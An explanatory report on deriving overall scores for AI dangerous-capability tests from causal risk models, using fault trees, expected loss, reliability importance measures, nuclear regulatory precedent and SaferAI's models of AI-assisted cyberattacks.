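# Deriving task weights from causal models of pathways to large-scale harm

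## Task weights and causal models of harm

AI developers and government institutes test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. These tests usually contain many tasks, but the people who use the results often want one overall score. To get it, they need to give each task a task weight, a number that sets how much the task, or the capability behind it, counts in the score. One proposal is to take the weights from a causal risk model, which explicitly lists the steps from a source of risk to a harm and gives each step a probability or quantity. Each task's weight then depends on how much the capability it measures adds to the expected harm.

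Every overall score depends on weights. A plain average over tasks weights each subject by its number of tasks, so a subject with forty tasks counts ten times as much as a subject with four. An average over subjects gives every subject the same weight, which is also a choice. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains and count each domain for 10% "to prioritize breadth". OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% on this scale, with 0% for long-term memory storage. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the same results would give about 32%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, though it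 retains nothing from one session to the next.

Tasks can be weighted equally, by simplicity, or by economic value. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives simpler environments more weight, with each counting for 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For economic value, *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) takes its tasks from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) weights each occupation in that benchmark by its sector's share of GDP and its own share of the sector's employment.

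Some tools let the user choose the weights. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines a safety score s and a capability score c, both out of 100, as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where the user sets w. Suppose one system has safety 90 and capability 70, and another has safety 60 and capability 30. Their combined scores are 90 and 60 at w = 0, but 30 and 70 at w = 1. The ranking therefore depends on w, and the formula gives no basis for choosing it. A causal risk model is an attempt to provide that basis.

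### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on the attacker's behaviour, the target and the exact path of the attack, and a test score covers none of these. The paper uses an older definition of risk from safety engineering, which has three parts: a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario is a pathway, a sequence of steps that ends in the harm. Engineers have several ways to write pathways down.

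A fault tree shows which combinations of events can cause one unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst starts from the top event and works backwards to its causes, which are connected by gates. An AND gate requires all its inputs to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, an AND gate gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and an OR gate gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its glossary entry *Fault tree*, also allows "M out of N" gates and has the analyst continue down to the level at which failure data exist. The minimal cut sets of the finished tree are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event.

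The inputs to a fault tree for a deliberate attack are the attacker's successes, rather than the equipment and operator failures in a reactor's fault tree, so each input added to an AND gate is another thing the attacker has to get right. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, needed an extra gate, CHOICE, for cases where any one of several techniques would do but the attacker can try only one in each attack. If two techniques have success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the combined probability lies between those numbers, depending on which technique attackers pick.

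An event tree runs forwards in time from a single starting event and splits at each point where something may succeed or fail. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that starts with the release of an AI model able to produce convincing phishing schemes. It splits on whether malicious users adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Each path leads to a different outcome, from minor disruption to a widespread failure of the power grid. Analysts often use event trees and fault trees together. In the NRC's entry *Top event*, the events across the top of the event tree are the systems needed to keep the plant safe, and each is the starting point of its own fault tree.

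A Bayesian network represents events or states as nodes and the dependencies between them as arrows. Each node has a table giving its probability under every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. An AND gate is the special case in which that probability is one if all the inputs occur and zero otherwise. The network matters most when steps share a cause. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. Each step then succeeds half the time on average, and a model that treats the steps as independent gives a probability of 0.25 for both. The correct figure is 0.41, because the same skilled attackers tend to pass both steps.

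This flexibility takes work, because the table for a yes-or-no node doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no node that points to it, and someone has to supply the entries. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as the one between attackers and defenders who keep adjusting to each other. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on which formalism suits which class of AI risk.

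### Expected loss

All these models can be used to calculate expected loss. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk of a scenario by multiplying how often something sets off the sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence then occurs, and the size of the resulting harm. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year, since AI might draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. The expected loss, usually per year, is the sum of these products over all pathways.

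From here on, this report uses a small invented example with one pathway, which people attempt 10 times a year. An attempt succeeds only if all three steps succeed: planning (probability 0.5), skilled work (0.02) and delivery (0.2). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the three can be multiplied. Each successful attempt causes 1,000 units of harm.

Expected loss = 10 × (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2) × 1,000 = 20 units a year

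The three probabilities multiply to 0.002, so on average one attempt in 500 succeeds. At 10 attempts a year, that is one success every 50 years. The average loss of 20 units a year therefore comes from an occasional year with a loss of 1,000, while most years have no loss.

The unit of harm could be dollars or deaths, and the choice affects everything computed from the model. In their cyber models, Murray, Quarks and colleagues count only economic damage in US dollars, for simplicity, though they note that attacks on critical infrastructure can also kill people. Task weights taken from such a model would reflect only economic damage.

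The baseline is the expected loss without the AI system, here 20 units a year. The uplift is the change in expected loss that comes from access to the system. If a system raised the probability of success at skilled work from 0.02 to 0.03 and changed nothing else, the expected loss would rise to 30 units a year and the uplift would be 10.

### The marginal contribution of a step

The marginal contribution of a capability is the change in expected loss when that capability changes and the rest of the model stays fixed, as in the last calculation. If an AI system adds 0.01 to the probability of a single step, the expected loss rises by 0.4 units a year if that step is planning, 1 unit if it is delivery, and 10 units if it is skilled work.

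Dividing each of these by 0.01 gives the rise in loss per unit of probability: 40 at planning, 1,000 at skilled work and 100 at delivery. These figures are slopes, so they apply even though a step that already succeeds half the time cannot gain a whole unit of probability. The slope at a step is the product of all the other factors, which for skilled work is 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 1,000. It also equals the total loss divided by the step's own probability, here 20 / 0.02. When all steps must succeed, the least likely step therefore has the steepest slope. This rule does not hold for an OR gate, where an attacker who already has an easy alternative gains little from a small improvement in a hard one.

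Frequency and harm have slopes too. One more attempt a year adds 2 units of expected loss, and one more unit of harm per success adds 0.02. A model that included only the steps could miss a large part of what AI changes. Across the nine cyber scenarios of Murray, Quarks and colleagues, all four factors (number of actors, attempts per actor, probability of success, damage per attack) contributed to the increase in risk, and none was the most important in every scenario. The example here holds frequency and harm fixed to keep the arithmetic short.

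A slope describes small changes around the present state. For larger changes, or for removing a step, risk analysts use other formulas, called importance measures, which can give a different ranking of the same steps.

### From steps to tasks

A step is an event in the world, such as an attacker completing the skilled work, and a task is an item in a test. A benchmark score can't go directly into a fault tree, because the tree's inputs are probabilities that a person using the AI system completes a step, and the score is how often the system solves an exercise. A score used to infer a value in the risk model is called an indicator.

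Murray, Barrett and colleagues make this inference by asking experts. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five for each value in the model. For each task, they ask the experts what the value would be if attackers had an AI system and this were the hardest task it could solve. A system can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on easier ones. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. A line through the final estimates gives the step's probability at every level of the benchmark, and its slope is the effect of the task score on that probability.

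"Effect" is shorthand here, because the score is only evidence of an ability that helps the attacker. The experts have to judge what else a system can probably do if it can solve the task, so a task may get weight for a step that it does not resemble. Murray, Quarks and colleagues tied each factor in their cyber models to either Cybench, a set of 40 security competition puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. Neither benchmark tests the ability to manipulate people, which some of the modelled attacks require, so the experts had to extrapolate from technical skill for those steps.

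With both kinds of effect in hand, the weight of a task follows from the chain rule of calculus. Write L for the expected loss, p for the probability of a step and s for the score on a task or suite of tasks, running from 0 to 1. A small rise in s moves each p by the effect of the score on that step, and each movement in p changes L by the slope at that step. Adding up over the steps gives

weight = sum over steps of (∂L/∂p) × (∂p/∂s)

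In an example with two suites of tasks, a system with a full score on Suite X raises the probability of planning by 0.2 and that of skilled work by 0.001. A system with a full score on Suite Y raises the probability of skilled work by 0.01 and changes no other probability. These effects increase linearly with the score.

| Step | Loss per unit of probability | X adds to probability | X adds to loss | Y adds to probability | Y adds to loss |
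|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Skilled work | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Delivery | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | | | 9 | | 10 |

Suite X gets a smaller weight than Suite Y, even though it changes a probability by twenty times as much, because difficulty in planning was not what made this attack rare. Suite X has 47% of the total weight and Suite Y has 53%. The weights can also be expressed in units of harm. A system that scores 0.5 on X and 0.8 on Y adds about 4.5 + 8 = 12.5 units a year to the expected loss.

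The figure of 9 is approximate because the chain rule adds effects that actually multiply. A full score on X alone raises the loss from 20 to 29.4 units, an increase of 9.4. The extra 0.4 arises because better planning lets more attempts reach the skilled-work stage, which has also become slightly easier.

A more serious weakness is that a small change in one estimate reverses the order of the two suites. If a full score on Y added 0.008 to skilled work instead of 0.01, its weight would be 8, below that of X. The experts would have to distinguish a 2.8% success rate from a 3% one, for an event that few of them have observed. Jackson and colleagues doubt that test results convert cleanly into such values, since most evaluations are designed for reproducible comparisons under controlled conditions, while a risk model requires estimates for adversaries who adapt.

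Some errors don't change the tasks' shares of the total weight. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of 10, the weights become 90 and 100, but the shares stay at 47% and 53%. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same interventions as most valuable. But a missing step, a wrong gate or a mistaken guess about what a score implies may not cancel out. The dispute is therefore over whether anyone can know the structure of such a model well enough for its weights to guide decisions better than simpler weights or no weights at all.

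## Ways to turn one risk model into weights

Two people who agree on every step, gate and number in a causal risk model can still derive different weights from it, because the weights also depend on the change they consider. That change could be a small improvement at one step, the removal of a step, or everything that a particular AI system does at once. Reliability engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s because they need to know which of a plant's many components deserve the most attention. Their formulas, called importance measures, also work for the steps of an attack if expected loss replaces the probability that the plant fails.

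In the three-step example, the steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5 (planning), 0.02 (skilled work) and 0.2 (delivery), and the expected loss L is 20 units a year. Below, p_j is the probability that step j succeeds, L(p_j = 1) is the expected loss if that step always succeeded, and L(p_j = 0) is the expected loss if it always failed.

### Small changes

Z. W. Birnbaum introduced the oldest of these measures in 1969. Birnbaum importance is the slope used in the previous section:

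B_j = ∂L/∂p_j = L(p_j = 1) − L(p_j = 0)

It measures how much the loss rises per unit of probability added at a step, which is 40 for planning, 1,000 for skilled work and 100 for delivery. This slope equals the difference on the right because the loss is linear in each probability when the others are fixed.

Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, shows that ranking steps by Birnbaum importance assumes that every probability changes by the same absolute amount. That assumption may be strange, because adding 0.01 to planning only takes it from 0.50 to 0.51, while adding 0.01 to skilled work raises the chance of success there by half. Birnbaum importance can't reflect this difference, since the slope at a step doesn't depend on that step's own probability.

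Elasticity, a measure from economics that reliability engineers call criticality importance, uses proportional changes instead:

E_j = (p_j / L) × ∂L/∂p_j

Elasticity is the percentage rise in loss for a 1% rise in the probability of a step. When all steps must succeed, the loss is a product, so a 1% rise in any factor raises it by 1%, and all three elasticities are 1. Elasticities can also be compared across different kinds of factor, because they have no units. The elasticity of frequency, for example, is 1, like the other three. Birnbaum importance is 2 units of loss per extra attempt for frequency and 1,000 units of loss per unit of probability for skilled work, and Borgonovo warns that comparing two such numbers is meaningless because their units differ.

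Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed a measure that makes the assumed change explicit. Their differential importance measure is the share of a small overall change in loss that comes from one step:

D_j = B_j dp_j / (sum over all steps k of B_k dp_k)

The analyst has to specify dp_j, the small change in the probability of step j. Equal absolute changes give shares of 3.5% for planning, 87.7% for skilled work and 8.8% for delivery. Equal proportional changes give each step a third.

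The shares always add up to 100%, and the share of a group of steps is the sum of its members' shares. This is useful for task weights because one suite of tasks often bears on several steps. Borgonovo explains that Birnbaum importance and elasticity have no version for groups, because a partial derivative describes a change in one variable at a time.

### Making a step impossible or certain

Two other measures come from Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC. Both involve a change as large as the model allows:

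risk reduction worth = L(p_j = 0) / L

risk achievement worth = L(p_j = 1) / L

Risk reduction worth is the fraction of the risk that would remain if the event could never happen. Borgonovo defines it this way, though many other texts use the reciprocal. In the example, Borgonovo's version is 0 for every step, because blocking any step blocks the whole pathway. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the loss would grow if a step always succeeded: 2 for planning, 50 for skilled work and 5 for delivery. Vesely and colleagues recommend risk reduction worth for choosing the improvements that can reduce risk most, and risk achievement worth for deciding which features most need to stay reliable.

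In a model with shared causes, "if a step always succeeded" can mean two things. In the previous section's example with skilled and unskilled attackers, each of two steps succeeded half the time on average, and 41% of attacks got through both. If an AI system carried every attacker past the first step, 50% of attacks would get through, and risk achievement worth would be about 1.2. An analyst might instead look only at attackers who passed the first step without such help. This group is mostly skilled, and 82% of it also passes the second step, which gives a risk achievement worth of 2. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, prove that these two kinds of calculation agree for every system only if the events are independent. The lower figure is the right one for the effect of an AI system, since the system would also help people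 who lack the skill to continue.

Fussell-Vesely importance carries the names of two reliability engineers, J. B. Fussell and W. E. Vesely. Fussell (1975), in *How to Hand-Calculate System Reliability and Safety Characteristics*, gave a simple way to calculate the importance of components, assuming that they fail independently. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip define his measure as the probability that, when the system has failed, at least one minimal cut set containing the component has failed. With expected loss it becomes

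FV_j = loss from pathways that include step j / L

This is the share of the present risk that involves the step. With only one pathway, the share is 100% each for planning, skilled work and delivery. These percentages can't be added together, because steps that share an AND gate account for the same loss. The group therefore has the same importance as each of its members.

Fussell-Vesely importance becomes informative when there are several pathways. If a second pathway without skilled work added 5 units a year, skilled work would be involved in 20 of 25 units, or 80%. The measure can therefore show which pathways matter, but not which step on a pathway is the hard one.

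### Dividing up a rise in loss

The measures so far change one step at a time or assume that all the changes are small. A capable AI system may make large changes to several steps at once, and someone may want to know how much of the rise in loss to attribute to each. Suppose a system multiplies the probability of planning by 1.5, of skilled work by 3 and of delivery by 1.5. The probabilities become 0.75, 0.06 and 0.3, and the expected loss rises by 115 units a year, from 20 to 135.

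How much a step adds depends on which changes have already happened. The change in skilled work adds 40 units if it comes first (from 20 to 60), 60 if it comes second (from 30 to 90) and 90 if it comes last (from 45 to 135). The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, according to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, as a way to assess what each player in a game can expect from it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition" that forms at random. With n steps in place of players, the formula is

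φ_j = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ L(S with j) − L(S) ]

where S runs over every set of steps that leaves out j, |S| is the number of steps in the set, and L(S) is the loss when the AI system has changed only the steps in S. Skilled work gets 63.3 of the 115 units, or 55%. Planning and delivery get 25.8 each, or 22%.

Murray and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the logarithm of the risk in their cyber models because the factors in those models multiply. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the order no longer matters and each step's share depends only on the logarithm of its multiplier. In the example, the shares become 21% for planning, 58% for skilled work and 21% for delivery. They say this also avoids giving necessary factors too little credit, which can happen when several of them split it. The method fails, however, if the AI system makes possible a step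 that nobody could do before, because no finite multiplier turns zero into a positive probability.

Shapley shares depend on the AI system being evaluated. If a system helped only with delivery, delivery would get a 100% share under the same risk model. Evaluators therefore can't use the shares as fixed task weights before they know how the system affects each step.

| Measure | Question | Planning | Skilled work | Delivery |
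|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum | How much does loss rise per unit of probability? | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Elasticity | By what percentage does loss rise if the probability rises by 1%? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Differential, equal absolute changes | What share of a small rise in loss comes from this step? | 3.5% | 87.7% | 8.8% |
| Differential, equal proportional changes | The same | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Risk reduction worth | What fraction of the loss remains if the step always fails? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
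| Risk achievement worth | By what factor does loss grow if the step always succeeds? | 2 | 50 | 5 |
| Fussell-Vesely | What share of the present loss involves the step? | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley | What share of this AI system's added loss belongs to the step? | 22% | 55% | 22% |
| Shapley, logarithms | What share of the rise in log loss belongs to the step? | 21% | 58% | 21% |

If evaluators scaled each row that has nonzero values to add up to 100%, skilled work's share of the weight would range from 33% to 88%, even though every row comes from the same model.

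### Sorting components in nuclear plants

Engineers use these measures to make decisions in nuclear regulation. *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* (10 CFR 50.69), a US rule from 2004, lets plant owners relax some special requirements, such as certain tests and inspections, for equipment that matters little to safety. The rule sorts equipment into four classes, based on whether it carries the traditional label "safety-related" and whether it performs a safety-significant function. Owners can relax the requirements for equipment that does not perform such a function, whatever its label.

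The rule itself contains no numerical cut-offs. Those are in a 2005 guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry association, whose process the NRC accepted in a trial regulatory guide. A component becomes a candidate for the safety-significant group if it meets any one of three criteria:

- its Fussell-Vesely importance, summed over all the ways it can fail, is above 0.005
- its highest risk achievement worth for an individual failure is above 2
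- its highest risk achievement worth for a failure that it shares with other components is above 20

The third cut-off is higher because it concerns redundant components that fail together, which has a larger effect than a single failure. In an example in the guideline, a valve has a summed Fussell-Vesely importance of about 0.011. Its risk achievement worth is 1.7 for its individual failures and 54 for a failure shared with two other valves. The valve therefore meets the first and third criteria.

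The guideline needs both measures because a very reliable component contributes little to the present risk, however serious its failure would be. For example, a component that fails with probability 0.0001 and is involved in 0.1% of the risk has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.001, well below the cut-off, but a risk achievement worth of about 11. An owner who used only Fussell-Vesely importance would class the component as unimportant and might stop the maintenance that keeps it reliable.

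The rule requires a panel of plant experts to make the categorisation, rather than basing it on these numbers alone. It also requires a peer review of the risk model and a review of the results at least once every two refuelling outages. NEI warns that one exaggerated part of a model can hide the importance of everything else. If a cautious analysis of flooding dominates the total, for example, the analyst calculates the measures again without it under the guideline. In a model of AI risk, a very pessimistic estimate of harm for one pathway could likewise hide the importance of the others.

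A cut-off also requires less precision than a weight. An error that moves a component's Fussell-Vesely importance from 0.02 to 0.04 would double a weight but changes nothing under the guideline. However, the cut-offs would not distinguish between the steps in the three-step example, since each has a Fussell-Vesely importance two hundred times the limit. A ranking can also go out of date once people act on it. Laitonen and Niemelä point out in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* that when a plant makes its critical components more reliable, their importance measures change too.

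### Scoring the danger of an AI system

For a danger score, evaluators want to know how much loss a system adds. If they estimate how much the system changes the probability of each step, they can use either Birnbaum importance or elasticity, because both give the same answer. The system in the example adds 0.25 to the probability of planning, 0.04 to skilled work and 0.1 to delivery. Multiplying these increases by the Birnbaum values gives 10, 40 and 10 units. Elasticities give the same figures, because the probabilities rise by 50%, 200% and 50%, and those percentages of 20 units are 10, 40 and 10. The two measures rank steps differently only when evaluators assume equal changes instead of estimating the actual ones.

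Birnbaum importance is therefore the natural measure for task weights, as long as the evaluators multiply it by how much the task score affects the step. The chain rule in the previous section does this multiplication. Risk achievement worth would suit a worst-case question, such as how high the risk could get if a future system made skilled work trivial. Fussell-Vesely importance is a poor choice here because it would give the same weight to help with an easy step and help with a hard one.

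But 10, 40 and 10 add up to 60, and the loss actually rises by 115. A weighted sum leaves out what happens when several steps change together. Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, give the full expansion for models of this type:

ΔL = sum of B_j Δp_j + sum over pairs of B_jk Δp_j Δp_k + terms for three or more steps

B_jk is the second derivative of the loss with respect to two steps. It measures the effect of changing both steps beyond the sum of their separate effects. The weighted sum includes only the first term, so it is a first-order approximation. In the example, the weighted sum is 60 units. Planning and skilled work together add another 20, skilled work and delivery add 20, and planning and delivery add 5. All three together add 10 more, so the total is 60 + 45 + 10 = 115.

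The expansion is exact for fault trees and Bayesian networks. The loss in these models is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each probability when the others are fixed, so the series has no terms beyond those for joint changes. If the AI system changed only skilled work, from 0.02 to 0.06, the weighted sum would give exactly the right answer, 40 units, because errors arise only when several steps change at once.

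As a result, two systems can have the same weighted score but very different effects. A system that raised only skilled work, from 0.02 to 0.08, would also score 60 and would add exactly 60 units of loss, while the system in the example adds nearly twice as much. Choosing other fixed weights can't correct this in general, because the missing terms depend on products of the changes.

The approximation can also overestimate the combined effect of several changes. Consider an OR gate with two independent alternatives, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If both rise by 0.1, adding the effects estimated from the slopes gives a rise of 0.15 in the combined probability. The actual rise is 0.14, from 0.44 to 0.58, because the sum counts twice the attackers who gain both alternatives.

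The problem mostly disappears for small changes. If the AI system's effects on the three steps were a tenth as large, the weighted sum would give 6 units and the true rise would be 6.46. Borgonovo and Smith propose finding the size of change at which interactions begin to matter, which they call the interaction threshold. If the three effects grow in proportion, the weighted sum misses less than 10% of the rise until the rise reaches a little under half of the baseline loss. Weights could therefore be adequate for a system that adds a few percent to the risk but quite misleading for one that multiplies it by seven.

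Evaluators could avoid the error by putting the estimated probabilities back into the risk model and reporting the resulting loss, here 135 units a year. This takes little work once the model exists, and the total score then doesn't need weights. Weights are still useful for showing which results the score depends on most, or for a quick estimate when the uplift is small. They do not show which new test would be worth running, because that depends on the decisions its result could change.

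### Choosing safeguards

Birnbaum importance can mislead people who choose safeguards based on how much loss they would prevent. Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, used an AI system to build a biological risk model from a policy report and estimate its values, as a proof of concept for a hackathon. Marx calculates Birnbaum importance as the difference in expected harm between an event happening and not happening, but describes it as the reduction in harm from an intervention that completely prevents the event. In the three-step example, skilled work has a Birnbaum importance of 1,000 units, but preventing it would reduce expected harm by only 20 units, the current total. The other 980 units are harm that would be added if skilled work always succeeded.

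Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip separate the two parts of Birnbaum importance. They suggest that a defender look at how the system's reliability changes when a component can no longer fail, and that a saboteur would look at how it changes when a working component breaks. For the attack steps, the defender's figure is 20 units at every step, while the saboteur's figure, the change from making a step certain, is 20 for planning, 980 for skilled work and 80 for delivery. Under independence, dividing the defender's figure by p_j, or the saboteur's by 1 − p_j, gives the Birnbaum importance. The same Birnbaum importances are therefore consistent with very different weights across steps for someone worried about new capabilities and equal weights for someone who can block any step completely.

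Risk reduction worth or Fussell-Vesely importance is the better starting point for safeguards that can block a step. If real safeguards can only make a step less likely, elasticities help. Halving the success rate of any one of planning, skilled work or delivery prevents 10 units a year. The choice then depends on which reduction is cheapest and most dependable, and the risk model doesn't include cost or dependability.

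Many AI safeguards, such as training a system to refuse certain requests, can remove the system's help with a step but can't make the step harder than it was without that help. The useful measure for these safeguards is Borgonovo and Smith's "total effect", which is the rise in loss when everything changes minus the rise when everything except one step changes. Removing the help with planning would lower the loss from 135 to 90 units, a reduction of 45. The reduction is 90 for skilled work and 45 for delivery. Twenty steps have more than a million possible combinations, but Borgonovo and Smith need only 42 runs of the model to find each step's individual, interaction and total effects. When they applied the method to NASA's risk model of a lunar mission, they found that managers who ignored interactions could focus on the wrong components.

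Total effects do not add up the way weights do. The three savings come to 180 units, more than the 115 the AI system added, because each saving includes its step's interactions with the others. A developer who removed the help with both planning and skilled work would save 105 units, not the 135 obtained by adding the two separate savings, leaving a loss of 30 units a year.

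## View one: compute weights from a full probabilistic model

One way to set task weights is to build the whole causal risk model, put a number on every part of it and calculate the weights from the result. The main advocates of this view work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that published its method and nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. They want a model to estimate yearly harm, with uncertainty, at every level of AI capability. Those estimates also determine the task weights, because a weight is the rate at which estimated harm rises with a test score.

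### The case for explicit numbers

AI companies mostly manage dangerous capabilities by adding certain safeguards when a system's test results reach a threshold. Murray and colleagues object that nobody measures risk in this process, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. Separate thresholds also miss combinations of capabilities. In the method paper, they argue that a capability of little concern alone can become dangerous together with another. In the three-step example, the joint effect was nearly twice the sum of the separate effects.

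They also want forecasts that can be shown to be wrong. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome, but if a model predicts a tenfold rise and the yearly damage figures stay flat, its builders know to look for a mistake. Numbers also help to locate disagreements. Two experts may both expect more ransomware, one because AI will attract new criminals and the other because existing criminals will succeed more often. They will notice this difference if the model requires a separate estimate for each effect.

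Regulators can set numerical limits on estimated risks. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. A capability threshold sets no such limit, because it includes no estimate of the harm to expect from a system just below it.

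The remaining argument is that a total is of limited use without its parts. If AI mainly brings in new attackers, the remedy may be to restrict access. If it mainly helps attackers past a particular defence, the remedy is to strengthen that defence. Defenders need a model that separates these effects to know which case applies, and evaluators need one to know which part of the attack has no good test.

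SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real attacks, but a testable prediction can be drawn from one of them about double extortion, in which a criminal group both encrypts and steals the victim's data. Once AI systems can solve every BountyBench task, the number of these attacks per group should rise enough for security companies to notice. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the rise came from AI, because AI systems and criminal habits are both changing quickly.

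### The Reactor Safety Study

The precedent for this approach is nuclear power. US regulators originally relied on the qualitative argument that physical barriers would keep radioactive material inside the plant even in a serious accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such accidents were extremely unlikely, which required probabilities.

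In 1975, the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), directed by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team drew event trees for the ways an accident could develop at two American plants and used fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail. They put the probability of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Critics objected to how the study treated human error and failures with a shared cause and, above all, to its narrow error bars. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the general method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

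Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators who misunderstood the situation cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk, and the accident was a small leak that human error made worse. Probabilistic analysis regained its standing afterward. The NRC now uses one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark, and the importance measures that sort plant components come from later versions of Rasmussen's trees.

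The accident supports the study's ranking of causes better than its total. If meltdowns happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, as the study estimated, there was only about a 2% chance of seeing one in the few hundred reactor-years that American plants had run by 1979. Task weights depend on the ranking rather than the total, so this is encouraging. But a single accident is compatible with many rankings, and the reactor analysts could look up how often pumps and valves fail, an advantage that attack modellers lack.

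### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's method has six steps, and several choices along the way affect the weights that come out at the end.

The team first chose which scenarios to model. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities in the method paper's example. Four cybersecurity experts helped the team choose nine, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals designs from a defence contractor. The team favoured attacks that were common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine are therefore not a representative sample of cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues say that covering total cyber risk would take many more models, because each scenario had to be narrow for its numbers to be credible.

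Next they decide how each attack works. Of the four factors in each model (actors, attempts, success and damage), the probability of success gets the most detail. For this, the team uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics (aims, such as getting into a network) and many techniques for achieving them. A tactic goes into a model only if failing at it would end the attack. All the tactics in a model are therefore necessary, as if they fed one large AND gate, and their probabilities multiply:

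P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × ...

Here s₁ is success at the first tactic, and P(s₂ | s₁) is the probability of success at the second given success at the first. OR nodes combine alternative techniques for the same tactic.

Conditioning each tactic on the one before it captures much of the effect of shared causes. If the earlier example with skilled and unskilled attackers had a third step like the first two, the true probability of passing all three would be 0.365. Treating the steps as independent gives 0.125, while the formula above gives 0.336. The formula becomes exact if the experts estimate each step's probability for an attacker who has already passed every earlier step.

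The models give some tactics a probability of 100%. For example, an attacker who fails to prepare doesn't attack at all, so the models count failed preparation as fewer attempts. AI can still improve preparation, but the models record the improvement at a later tactic, such as a higher chance of getting into the network. A benchmark that tested preparation would therefore get weight only through other tactics.

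For the third step, the baseline, Murray and colleagues collected figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely used AI. One expert reviewed each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, they falsified three of twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it out. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about that reviewer, but data are still scarce. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so nobody knows the success rates of individual steps well.

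The team considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators and kept Cybench and BountyBench. They wanted benchmarks that current systems could not yet solve completely, with realistic tasks, fixed scoring and a clear order of difficulty. Most candidates failed because they used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. The team generally used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for factors that involve exploiting flaws in real software.

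Experts then estimate each factor at several benchmark levels. For ransomware against small companies, nine of the 43 experts the team approached each gave 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model simulating five different experts. The team didn't ask about factors whose baseline probability was already at least 85%. Leaving these out has little effect, since raising a factor from 85% to 100% would increase the total risk by at most 18%.

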